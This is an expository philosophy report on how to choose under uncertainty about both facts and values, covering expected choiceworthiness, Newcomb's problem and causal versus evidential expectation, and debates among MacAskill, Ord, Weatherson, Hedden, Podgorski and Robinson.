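# Choosing when unsure which values are correct: combining value hypotheses, and causal or evidential expectations over them

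## Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Evaluative uncertainty is uncertainty about which values or moral principles are correct. Decision theory usually deals with uncertainty about facts, including facts about what one's acts would bring about. Most people who face a hard choice have both kinds of uncertainty. Philosophers have a well-developed theory of how to choose when unsure of the facts, but they disagree about how far it applies to uncertainty about values, and some deny that it applies at all.

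According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, theologians were already debating how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question towards the end of the twentieth century, often in connection with abortion, and have given it sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

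### Telling the two apart

In an example from Brian Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?*, someone wants to help a friend with a headache but does not know whether the pills at hand are painkillers or rat poison. This is descriptive uncertainty, which is uncertainty about non-evaluative facts. The person has no doubt that poisoning a friend is bad, so a reliable label on the bottle would resolve the uncertainty.

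*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces evaluative uncertainty with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. By stipulation, she knows every relevant fact about what the money could do. She still does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

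The same authors imagine a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do and is unsure only how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now. A real government would also be unsure how much warming the tax would prevent and at what cost. Better climate research would reduce its uncertainty about warming, but not about how much the interests of future people should count.

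A simple way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart is to imagine that the agent knows all the facts and ask what she would still be unsure of. Whether fish feel pain is a question of fact, though it sounds like a moral one. She could know that they do and still be unsure how much their pain matters, which is a question of values.

MacAskill and colleagues think that evaluative uncertainty should be the norm because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. They cite psychological research in which subjects who claimed 98% certainty were wrong about 30% of the time. They acknowledge that applying this finding to ethics is an extrapolation, since nobody can check moral opinions against known correct answers. Their argument from disagreement does not depend on that extrapolation.

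### Credence, value and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Credences obey the axioms of probability, so if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, an agent's credences in them add up to 1. A value function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A value hypothesis is one candidate for the correct values, such as the view that only human welfare matters, and is represented by a value function where possible. Another term in the literature is choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given hypothesis is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it if that hypothesis is correct. Choiceworthiness is broader than the goodness of consequences because the reasons might include a promise or somebody's rights.

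The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(A) = Σ P(O if A) × V(O)

Here A is the option, O ranges over the possible outcomes, P is the agent's credence and V the value function. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a physician named Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial one and −100 to death. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has an expected value of 90. So Jill should prescribe drug A, although she is certain that one of the other two would do better.

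### What the numbers mean

That calculation assumes that 90 is the right number for a partial cure, not just some number between −100 and 100. What we can infer from such numbers depends on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies these types, three of which matter for value.

| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What one can say | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
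| Ordinal | any relabelling that keeps the order | A is better than B | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add any number | A beats B by twice as much as C beats D | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | A is twice as good as B | length |

Temperature shows the difference between the lower two rows. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68. The second temperature is twice the first only in Celsius, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. Comparisons between gaps don't depend on this, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30 on either scale.

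Expected value requires an interval scale, because an ordinal scale doesn't contain enough information. If the partial cure is assigned −50 instead of 90, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but drug A's expected value becomes −50, which is lower than the gamble's. Doubling all the original numbers and adding 7 gives drug A an expected value of 187 and each of the other options 7, so the ranking doesn't change. The choice doesn't depend on the additional information that a ratio scale would provide.

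The standard way to get such numbers, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses an agent's preferences between gambles. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it step by step. The method assigns 0 to the worse of two outcomes and 1 to the better. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome for sure and a gamble with a 1/5 chance of the better outcome and a 4/5 chance of the worse, the third outcome gets the value 1/5. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, the method fixes every other value once she has chosen which outcomes get 0 and 1. That choice is a convention, so if V represents her preferences, aV + b represents them equally well for any positive a and any b.

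The conventions that set a value scale's unit and zero matter only when an agent compares value hypotheses. The unit fixes how large a difference in value is, and the level fixes where zero lies. Two hypotheses are unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the gap between two options on one hypothesis is, for example, three times the gap between two options on the other. They are level-comparable if it makes sense to say that an option has a higher value on one hypothesis than some option has on the other. An agent who wants to average across hypotheses needs comparable units, because stretching one hypothesis's scale gives it more influence on the result. She usually doesn't need comparable levels, because adding a constant to every value on one hypothesis changes each option's average by the same amount, at least if her credence in that hypothesis is the same whichever option she considers.

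### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expectation

Decision theorists disagree about how to read the phrase "O if A" in the formula for expected value. Their standard test case is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. She knows all this and wants only money.

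| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential expectation weights each state of the world S by the agent's credence in it conditional on her performing the act:

Evidential expectation of A = Σ P(S given A) × V(A and S)

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a worked version in which the agent is 95% confident that the forecast is right. Let value equal dollars. Then:

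- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

Taking one box has a much higher expected value. With these payoffs, it ranks first whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable.

A causal expectation uses credences about what the act would bring about and holds fixed whatever it cannot influence. In David Lewis's version the weights attach to dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full hypothesis, outside the agent's influence, about what each available act would lead to:

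Causal expectation of A = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Newcomb's problem has two that matter, one for each possible content of the opaque box. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is there. Then:

- One box: 1,000,000 × q
- Both boxes: 1,001,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

Both boxes win by exactly 1,000 whatever q is. An agent who puts q at one half gets 500,000 against 501,000.

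The two theories disagree because the agent's choice is strong evidence about the contents of the opaque box but has no effect on them. Evidential decision theorists rate an act by how good the news would be that one is going to perform it, and they point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would cause, and nothing the agent does now can put money in the box. On their account, the one-boxers who got rich had better options, a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller amount. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it.

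Philosophers remain divided. According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. The dispute also arises in cases without a predictor. If a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless, then smoking is evidence of a higher cancer risk but doesn't raise that risk. Causal and evidential expectations can therefore differ here too.

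Robert Stalnaker, followed by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, calculated causal expected value by weighting each outcome by the agent's credence in the counterfactual "if I did A, O would result". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that this agrees with Lewis's formula on a few assumptions, chiefly that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, that assumption fails. Both counterfactuals about a bet on the coin are then false, so the weights are zero and even a terrible bet gets a value of 0. Lewis avoided this problem by letting dependency hypotheses specify chances.

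### Three senses of "ought"

Maximizing either kind of expectation yields advice that depends on the agent's beliefs, but "ought" does not always depend on beliefs. Hedden distinguishes three senses of the word. What one *objectively* ought to do depends on how things actually are. What one *subjectively* ought to do depends on one's beliefs about the facts, but not on one's moral uncertainty. What one *super-subjectively* ought to do depends on one's beliefs about both facts and values. Jill objectively ought to prescribe whichever of drugs B and C is the cure, but subjectively ought to prescribe drug A.

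To pull the super-subjective sense apart from the other two takes a case where the facts are known. MacAskill and colleagues supply one. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. She knows what each use of the drug would do and is certain that welfare simply adds up. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. Adding up the welfare that counts on each hypothesis gives these totals:

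| | Only human welfare counts | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Suppose that chimpanzee welfare does count equally. Then Susan objectively ought to give all of the drug to Charlotte. She also subjectively ought to do so, because she has no false or uncertain beliefs about the facts. Yet given her doubts about values, giving it all to Charlotte would be reckless, and so would giving it all to Anne. Splitting the drug is only slightly wrong on either hypothesis, so it is hard to deny that in some sense she ought to split it.

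Susan concludes that she ought to split the drug, though she knows that splitting is wrong on both hypotheses. This "ought" must have a separate sense. If the word had only one meaning, her conclusion would contradict everything she finds credible about ethics, and she would have to revise her credences, which she plainly has no reason to do.

Hedden tentatively concludes that the super-subjective "ought" has no important role in ethics. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson share the doubt on different grounds. Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. Weatherson objects that an agent who hedges between moral theories cares about rightness as such, a kind of fetishism, when she should care about the people her act affects. MacAskill and colleagues reply that even an agent with objectionable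 concerns can act more or less rationally in light of them. They also deny that caring about rightness keeps an agent from caring about people.

The reply about rationality may not establish a further *moral* "ought", but a good question about coherence remains: what should a conscientious agent choose, given her credences about facts and values? From here on, this report uses "ought" in that super-subjective sense, read as a standard of rationality.

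Existing work often simplifies one side of the problem. MacAskill and colleagues generally assume that the agent knows the facts. Hedden allows both uncertainties, but the formula he examines conditions only the credences in outcomes on the act, not the credences in moral theories. He notes that conditioning outcomes on the act is the evidential reading, then sets aside the dispute with causal decision theory. Leaving the credences in moral theories unconditional makes no difference if an agent's acts give her no evidence about which values are correct, but that is an assumption.

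An agent who is uncertain about both facts and values faces three questions. How should she combine rival value hypotheses into one choice, by averaging choiceworthiness weighted by her credences or by some other rule? How should she represent the possibilities if each must settle both what the world is like and what is valuable in it? Should she take a causal or an evidential expectation over each kind of uncertainty, and must she use the same one for both?

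## Expected choiceworthiness and the argument from analogy

The best-known rule for combining value hypotheses copies the way decision theorists handle uncertainty about facts. The agent takes an option's choiceworthiness on each hypothesis, multiplies it by her credence in that hypothesis and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected choiceworthiness, and she chooses an option for which it is highest:

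EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here A is the option, each Tᵢ is a value hypothesis, C(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in it, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if Tᵢ is correct.

Suppose that a diner must choose between a steak and a vegetarian meal. She has credence 0.7 that eating meat is harmless, in which case the steak is worth +1 because she would enjoy it more. She has credence 0.3 that eating meat is seriously wrong, in which case the steak is worth −10. The vegetarian meal is worth 0 on both hypotheses. Then:

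- Steak: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3
- Vegetarian meal: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0

By this rule, she should order the vegetarian meal even though she thinks the steak is probably the better choice. If p is her credence that eating meat is seriously wrong, the steak's expected choiceworthiness is 1 − 11p, so she should avoid it whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The rule also fits the case of Susan, who can split her drug between a human and a chimpanzee. Splitting it has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, against 50 for giving all of it to either patient.

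The results in such examples depend heavily on the numbers. Averaging makes sense only if the two hypotheses share a common scale, and a hypothesis with enormous stakes can dominate the total even at a tiny credence. Leaving out a hypothesis can also change the answer. For example, someone who gives some credence to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the extremely poor, and is sure that giving is at least permissible, may seem bound to give. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, reply that most people also have some credence that they have more reason to spend the money on themselves or their families. Using a rough estimate based on intuitions about rescuing drowning children, they suggest that a 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to require giving, and that a credence below 1% may not be. In *Practical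 Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill complains that philosophers have so far drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

When the facts are uncertain too, the natural extension is to work out each option's expected value on each hypothesis and then average those results. Hedden writes this as:

Σ P(Tᵢ) × Σ P(Oⱼ given A) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ)

The inner sum runs over possible outcomes Oⱼ, and Vᵢ is the value function of hypothesis Tᵢ. The credences in outcomes are the same for every hypothesis, which causes a problem.

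### The argument from analogy

Why should an agent's doubts about values count at all? The main argument runs:

1. Uncertainty about facts affects what someone should do.
2. Uncertainty about values does not differ from uncertainty about facts in any way that matters here.
3. So uncertainty about values affects what someone should do as well.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, because cases like Jill's, in which a physician avoids a drug that might kill her patient, are hard to explain without it. The dispute is about the second premise. The conclusion could be that evaluative uncertainty matters in some way, perhaps less than an equal factual risk, or that it matters in exactly the same way. MacAskill and Ord defend the stronger version. They are open to replacing plain averages with a rule more sensitive to risk, such as Lara Buchak's, provided the same rule applies to both kinds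 of uncertainty.

Their case for the second premise starts from the many kinds of proposition people can be unsure about. Some concern biology and others don't, some are necessary and others contingent, and some can be known by reflection alone while others require observation. None of these differences seems to call for a different decision theory, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for propositions about value.

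Expected choiceworthiness is calculated from credences, and people can have credences about necessary truths. One might object that moral principles, if true, are necessarily true, so there is no real chance that utilitarianism is true in the way there is a real chance that a coin will land heads. MacAskill and Ord answer with the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. Whether it is a 7 is also a necessary matter, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 and be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet.

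MacAskill and Ord's other main argument concerns someone who doesn't know which kind of uncertainty she has. Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal if it is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person in the morally relevant sense. If only factual uncertainty counted, she might be required to avoid chicken if her doubt were factual but free to eat it if her doubt were moral. It could then be worth a great deal of effort to find out which it was before deciding what to eat, and MacAskill and Ord find this bizarre.

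They also use a case that does not involve averaging. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She has high credence that animal welfare has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one of her hypotheses and no worse on the other. Choosing the foie gras seems to be a mistake, even if animals don't matter. The case supports only the weaker conclusion, since one can accept that judgment without accepting any particular exchange rate between the hypotheses.

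### The case for leaving evaluative uncertainty out

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the second premise and admits that his position is unintuitive. He compares two cases. Carla wants to sweeten a cake for a fundraiser from an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that it is permissible, but she still has some doubt. Weatherson thinks that it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, even if it holds sweetener, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating her steak. He also thinks that a woman does nothing wrong by having an abortion if she is nearly certain, and right, that it is permissible.

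Weatherson begins with the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Someone sure of this principle could never remain almost sure that eating meat was permissible for her, because as soon as she noticed her doubt, she could infer that eating meat was wrong. He finds this absurd, since moral questions are hard and doubt about them is reasonable.

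This objection does not apply to the expected choiceworthiness rule. The rule concerns what is rational given the agent's doubts, so she can accept its conclusion and remain unsure which acts are wrong. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, adds that nothing follows from the mere possibility that an act is wrong. One also has to know how wrong it might be and the reasons for doing it. He therefore rejects the simple principle too. Weatherson expects such replies and argues mainly against the analogy itself.

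Weatherson argues that Martha is more like someone unsure about the nature of well-being than she is like Carla. He gives the example of Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful but doesn't move him, and he has nothing more to learn from it. Bob thinks, correctly, that appreciating beauty is not in itself good for him, though a respected colleague disagrees. Weatherson judges that Bob is perfectly rational to walk home, even though a visit would have almost no downside and might, for all Bob knows, make his life go better.

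MacAskill and Ord think the example misleads because a gallery visit with no downside is hard to imagine. They change it so that Bob chooses between two equally long routes home, one of which passes great architecture he has not seen. Taking that route does seem sensible. They also describe Rebecca, who is evenly split between thinking that a good life consists of pleasure and that it consists of self-realization. She can have a life with almost as much pleasure as the most pleasant one and almost as much self-realization as the most dedicated one. Few people would advise her to gamble on an extreme. Rebecca's case is better evidence than Bob's because more is at stake and the sensible choice is clearer.

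Weatherson's deeper complaint is that hedging is fetishistic, a charge he adapts from the philosopher Michael Smith. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so, he argues, she could only be moved to refuse the steak by a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Hedden's complaint is narrower. He thinks a good person may want to deliberate further about morality and may let her conclusions guide her, but that hedging between moral theories is fetishistic.

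Sepielli denies that Martha needs any such motive. She has some credence that the cow's suffering matters, and the suffering itself can move her to a corresponding degree. People often act on possibilities they don't fully believe, as when someone drives to a shop that may be closed. If asked why, Martha would probably say that she might be doing something wrong, but Sepielli explains this by the conventions of conversation, since answering "because the cow would suffer" would suggest she was convinced its suffering counts. The charge of fetishism has even less force in other cases. Members of a medical review board may be certain that patients' autonomy and well-being both matter, and can plainly care about both, while being unsure only how to weigh them.

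Weatherson's concessions weaken the argument further. He allows that the risk of being cowardly or of free-riding on others can properly motivate someone. He also admits that he has no fully satisfying account of people who make great sacrifices because their conscience tells them an act is right. His view commits him to saying that they are moved by whatever makes the act right, even when they can't identify it.

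**Moral advice.** Weatherson also discusses an analogy from the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can pursue a research project by plan A or by plan B, which involves slightly more paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee consider plan B permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. It seems terrible for Frank to choose plan A to save himself some paperwork. Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to take his committee seriously, and that the four members probably know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't. If everyone knew all the effects and the four were simply committed Kantians, he thinks their opinion should not matter to Frank at all. Removing the factual uncertainty makes the example less compelling, but the two sides disagree about whether it would then have any force, so the example can't settle their dispute.

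Hedden says that one purpose of an "ought" sensitive to uncertainty is to avoid making what people ought to do depend on things they can't know, such as the contents of an unlabelled bottle. He suggests that if basic moral truths can be known by reflection alone, nobody lacks access to them in this way, though he grants that they might be far from obvious. A good reply is that the thousandth digit of π can also be known by reflection, yet someone who has to bet on it before working it out should go by her credence.

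Another purpose is to give usable advice. Hedden thinks that an agent who is unsure about morality usually needs to deliberate more, and that she already has ordinary moral and epistemic reasons to do so. But Susan has two dying patients and must act now, so advice to keep deliberating doesn't help her. For cases like hers, Hedden has to fall back on the claim that wanting advice about hedging is fetishistic.

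A third reason for wanting an "ought" that takes account of factual ignorance is that such ignorance often excuses people from blame. Harman (2015) denies that moral ignorance excuses, and concludes that people should do what morality actually requires. In Weatherson's example, Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, where the food unexpectedly makes him ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, because he sincerely believes this is right. He thinks that when they discover their mistakes, Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, but Hannah has nothing to reproach herself for. Hedden adds that even if moral ignorance did excuse, no special "ought" would follow. For example, a brutal childhood may partly excuse a man's violence, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

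MacAskill and Ord answer that most people who think evaluative uncertainty should count are proposing a standard of rationality, not a further moral requirement. These people can therefore agree that Hannibal wronged his daughter and deserves blame. Hannibal was also confident in his mistaken view, so we can learn little from his case about how to act when in doubt. If he had seriously doubted his view, the rule would have counted that doubt in his daughter's favour.

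**Regress.** An agent can also be unsure how to act when unsure about values. Weatherson imagines someone whose credence is divided among three moral theories, X, Y and Z. Positive numbers play no role in his example, and an option is permissible on a theory if its value there is 0:

| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
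| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | −8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | −7 | 0.5 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |

D is best if she should maximize expected choiceworthiness, and B is best if she should choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. (Weatherson gives D an expected value of −2, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.) She can't decide between these rules, so she avoids the option that each ranks worst and chooses C, which neither ranks first. Weatherson concludes that every theory must at some point impose a standard that an agent might sincerely reject. He would rather that standard be about what is really valuable than be a technical one about handling doubt.

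This is a real difficulty, but it also arises with uncertainty about the facts. Someone unsure about the facts can be unsure how to act, and Weatherson does not conclude that Carla may ignore the arsenic.

None of these arguments identifies a difference that clearly defeats the second premise. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field thinks that cases with the structure of Jill's can explain away the apparent asymmetry. Hedden's separate, technical objection is that there is no principled way to compare values across moral theories. If it succeeds, the expected choiceworthiness rule fails even if evaluative uncertainty ought to count.

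### When beliefs about facts depend on beliefs about values

Podgorski points out in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* that an agent's credences about facts and values sometimes depend on each other. The discussion so far has assumed that they are independent. Suppose Ulrikke is wise and good, and spends every Saturday volunteering for what she judges to be the worthiest cause. A friend who becomes more confident that relieving poverty matters most should also become more confident that Ulrikke is at the homeless shelter.

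Podgorski uses this kind of connection to build a counterexample. An angel brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. In a second version, a devil brings the box and tells her that something very bad will happen if she opens it. In each version, Heloise knows that the visitor understands perfectly what is good and bad and is speaking honestly. Clearly, she should open the box in the first version and leave it shut in the second.

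She then shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. One of them is inside, and opening the box will release it. She divides her credence equally between two value hypotheses:

| | Hypothesis A (0.5) | Hypothesis B (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| An azzip is released | +1 | −2 |
| A buzzip is released | −2 | +1 |

The angel's box must contain an azzip if hypothesis A is correct and a buzzip if hypothesis B is correct. For the devil's box it is the other way round. In both versions, then, Heloise has a credence of 0.5 that the box contains an azzip. The squeal should make no difference to what she does.

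Suppose hypothesis A is correct. If only her uncertainty about facts counts, the expected value of opening either box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should leave both shut, including the one she knows to be good. The same is true if B is correct instead. A different attitude to risk wouldn't help, because the correct value function and her credences about the contents of the box are the same in both versions.

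The formula that averages across hypotheses fails as well. Opening the box has an expected value of −0.5 on each hypothesis, so its average is also −0.5 for both boxes. The formula includes both kinds of uncertainty but leaves out the connection between them. Podgorski's repair is to use, for each hypothesis, the agent's credences about outcomes on the assumption that the hypothesis is correct:

Σ P(Tᵢ) × Σ P(Oⱼ given A and Tᵢ) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ)

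If A is correct, the angel's box certainly contains an azzip, which A values at +1. If B is correct, it certainly contains a buzzip, which B values at +1. Opening the angel's box therefore scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and opening the devil's scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. When credences about facts and values are independent, the repaired formula gives the same results as the original.

Podgorski notes that someone who ignores evaluative uncertainty might reply that Heloise should care about things like suffering and not about goodness as such, so what she knows about goodness is irrelevant. He answers that the angel could just as well promise that opening the box would be fair and kind. Caring about fairness and kindness hardly seems fetishistic.

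Another response is to take the values that are in fact correct, even if the agent doubts them, and use her credences about facts on the assumption that they are correct. This gives the right answer about the boxes but not about a further case. Tom is rightly convinced that only pleasure and suffering matter. His friend Huck is mistakenly confident that property rights are inviolable. Tom proposes stealing a book that both believe to contain all moral truths. Huck knows that Tom will be pleased if the book supports him and will go on a destructive rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects the rampage and thinks stealing is wrong. But on the assumption that Tom's view is correct, the book will almost certainly support Tom, so by this proposal Huck should help steal it, even though no reasonable motive of his would lead him to do so.

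One could still insist that rational people are never unsure about values and so can never be in Heloise's situation. Podgorski replies that moral theory is hard and that uncertainty about it is not normally a sign of irrationality.

### Robinson's reply and three varieties of dependence

In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Robinson calls those who hold that only descriptive uncertainty matters "Excluders". She thinks they can handle the case of Heloise's boxes. Heloise is certain that the angel is trustworthy, which is a descriptive fact about the angel. Given this fact, opening the box is worth +1, so Heloise doesn't need to consult her credences about creatures or value hypotheses.

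Robinson supports this with an example that involves no doubt about values. A friend offers you a pie. She is kind to you 90% of the time, so you expect a delicious pie (+1) rather than one filled with exploding ink (−2). You can see that it is either an "azzi" or a "buzzi" pie, but you don't know which name the bakery gives to the exploding ones. The expected value of eating it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. If an enemy who is kind only 10% of the time offers it, the expected value is −1.7. Someone who considered only the two names, and treated azzi pies as the good ones, would get −0.5 in both cases. She would be leaving out what she knows about the person offering the pie, and Robinson thinks Podgorski's calculation leaves out the same kind of information.

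The comparison is imperfect. The names of the pies matter only because of what is inside them, and a better table can include that. But releasing a buzzip is worth −2 if hypothesis A is correct, whoever delivered the box. If the Excluder adds the angel's honesty to the table but still distinguishes the two creatures, the expected value remains −0.5. To get +1 she must leave the creatures out of the table, and she needs a reason to do so. Robinson herself says that if her reply does not exclude evaluative uncertainty, Excluders need a better account of what makes uncertainty relevant.

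She is also unpersuaded by the case of Sophie and the chicken. Even people who think that evaluative uncertainty counts may sometimes have reason to investigate their own credences, so it need not be absurd to investigate what kind of uncertainty one has. Excluders can add that the result might not help Sophie, because if her doubt is evaluative, what she should do depends on the correct values, which she doesn't know.

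Robinson nevertheless thinks that dependence could cause Excluders a more serious problem by making their view inconsistent. On her first account, an agent's uncertainty is relevant to a rule if some change in the agent's credences would change what she ought to do by that rule, and her uncertainty doesn't prevent her from knowing what she ought to do by it. In Jill's case, uncertainty about which drug is the cure is relevant to maximizing expected value, but uncertainty about which drug is older is not. Robinson then describes three varieties of dependence and argues that each seems to make evaluative uncertainty relevant by the Excluders' own rules.

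*Evidential dependence* holds when someone is unsure about a descriptive fact and an evaluative fact, and the two are not probabilistically independent for her. In Robinson's adapted example of the virtuous volunteer, you have to deliver an urgent message to Zoe, who spends her Saturdays on what she considers the worthiest cause. If relieving poverty is most valuable, she is probably at the homeless shelter. If building relationships is most valuable, she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. You can reach only one place in time. Excluders agree that you should go where you think Zoe is more likely to be. But a change in your credences about value would change where you expect to find her, and therefore where you should go, so your evaluative uncertainty counts as relevant.

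*Identity dependence* holds when uncertainty about a descriptive fact is just another way of expressing uncertainty about an evaluative one. For example, suppose Tia must decide at once whether to let doctors double her child's intelligence with an injection. One moral theory she takes seriously favours the injection and another forbids it. She also believes that a newly created superintelligent machine knows everything and would truthfully answer any question. Her doubt about which theory is correct can then be described as doubt about what the machine would answer. Excluders should ignore her doubt under the first description but take it into account under the second. But what Tia ought to do can't depend on how we describe her doubt.

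*Higher-order dependence* holds when someone is unsure whether she has evaluative uncertainty, as Sophie is. The kind of uncertainty she has is a fact about her mind, so it seems that Excluders should take her doubt about it into account. Robinson gives eating chicken a value of −10 if chickens are persons and +2 if they are not, with a credence of 0.5 in each. If Sophie's doubt about whether chickens are persons is descriptive, the expected value of eating chicken is −4. If it is evaluative and chickens are not persons, Excluders should use the true value, +2. With credence 0.25 that her doubt is descriptive and 0.75 that it is evaluative, the overall figure is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. But Sophie can't calculate this, because she doesn't know whether to use +2 or −10 in the second term. Her evaluative doubt therefore prevents her from using her uncertainty about her own mind, which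 seemed purely descriptive.

Robinson thinks that Excluders can escape all three arguments by changing two definitions. They can classify uncertainty by its source, so that it counts as evaluative if it is, or results from, uncertainty about a fundamental evaluative fact, even when the question seems descriptive. In Tia's case, this means setting aside any descriptive facts that she could work out if she knew the correct values, including what the machine would answer. The remaining facts would not settle her question, so her uncertainty is evaluative under either description and Excluders can ignore it. Likewise, if Sophie's doubt about chickens is evaluative, so is her doubt about what kind of doubt she has. She then can't work out what she should do, a result that Excluders already accept for people who don't know the correct values.

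Zoe's case calls for the other change. Knowing where she was would tell you where to go, but knowing which cause was worthiest would not make you certain where she was. Your uncertainty about where to go therefore counts as descriptive. Excluders can then say that uncertainty is relevant only if the best procedure for working out what to do uses it. The procedure here uses your credences about Zoe's location, but not the credences about value on which they are based.

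Robinson concludes that dependence gives no decisive reason to reject the Excluders' view, though she does not argue that the view is true. She thinks the real disagreement is about whether people should ever hedge between moral theories. Excluders must concede that a change in someone's credences about values can change what that person should do, as it does in Zoe's case.

The method of classification also seems fragile. Suppose Zoe's moral judgement were infallible and she always acted on it. If you knew the worthiest cause, you would then know where she was, so her location would be one of the facts to set aside, like the machine's answer. Your uncertainty about where to deliver the message would apparently become evaluative, and Excluders would have to ignore it. It is hard to believe that a small improvement in Zoe's reliability could make your best guess about where she is irrelevant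 to where you should look for her.

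## Putting value hypotheses on a common scale

An average across value hypotheses makes sense only if their numbers share a unit, and the numbers that represent a single hypothesis have no natural unit. Suppose that an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses about three options:

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

With the numbers as given, A, B and C average 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so A is best. But the numbers 0, k and 2k represent H2 just as well as 0, 1 and 2, for any positive k. The averages then become 1.5, k/2 and k. A is best if k is below 1.5 and C is best if k is above it, but neither hypothesis on its own determines k.

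The choice of zero point for each hypothesis doesn't affect the ranking of options here, but it can if the agent's credences in the hypotheses depend on which option it considers, as they may on an evidential reading.

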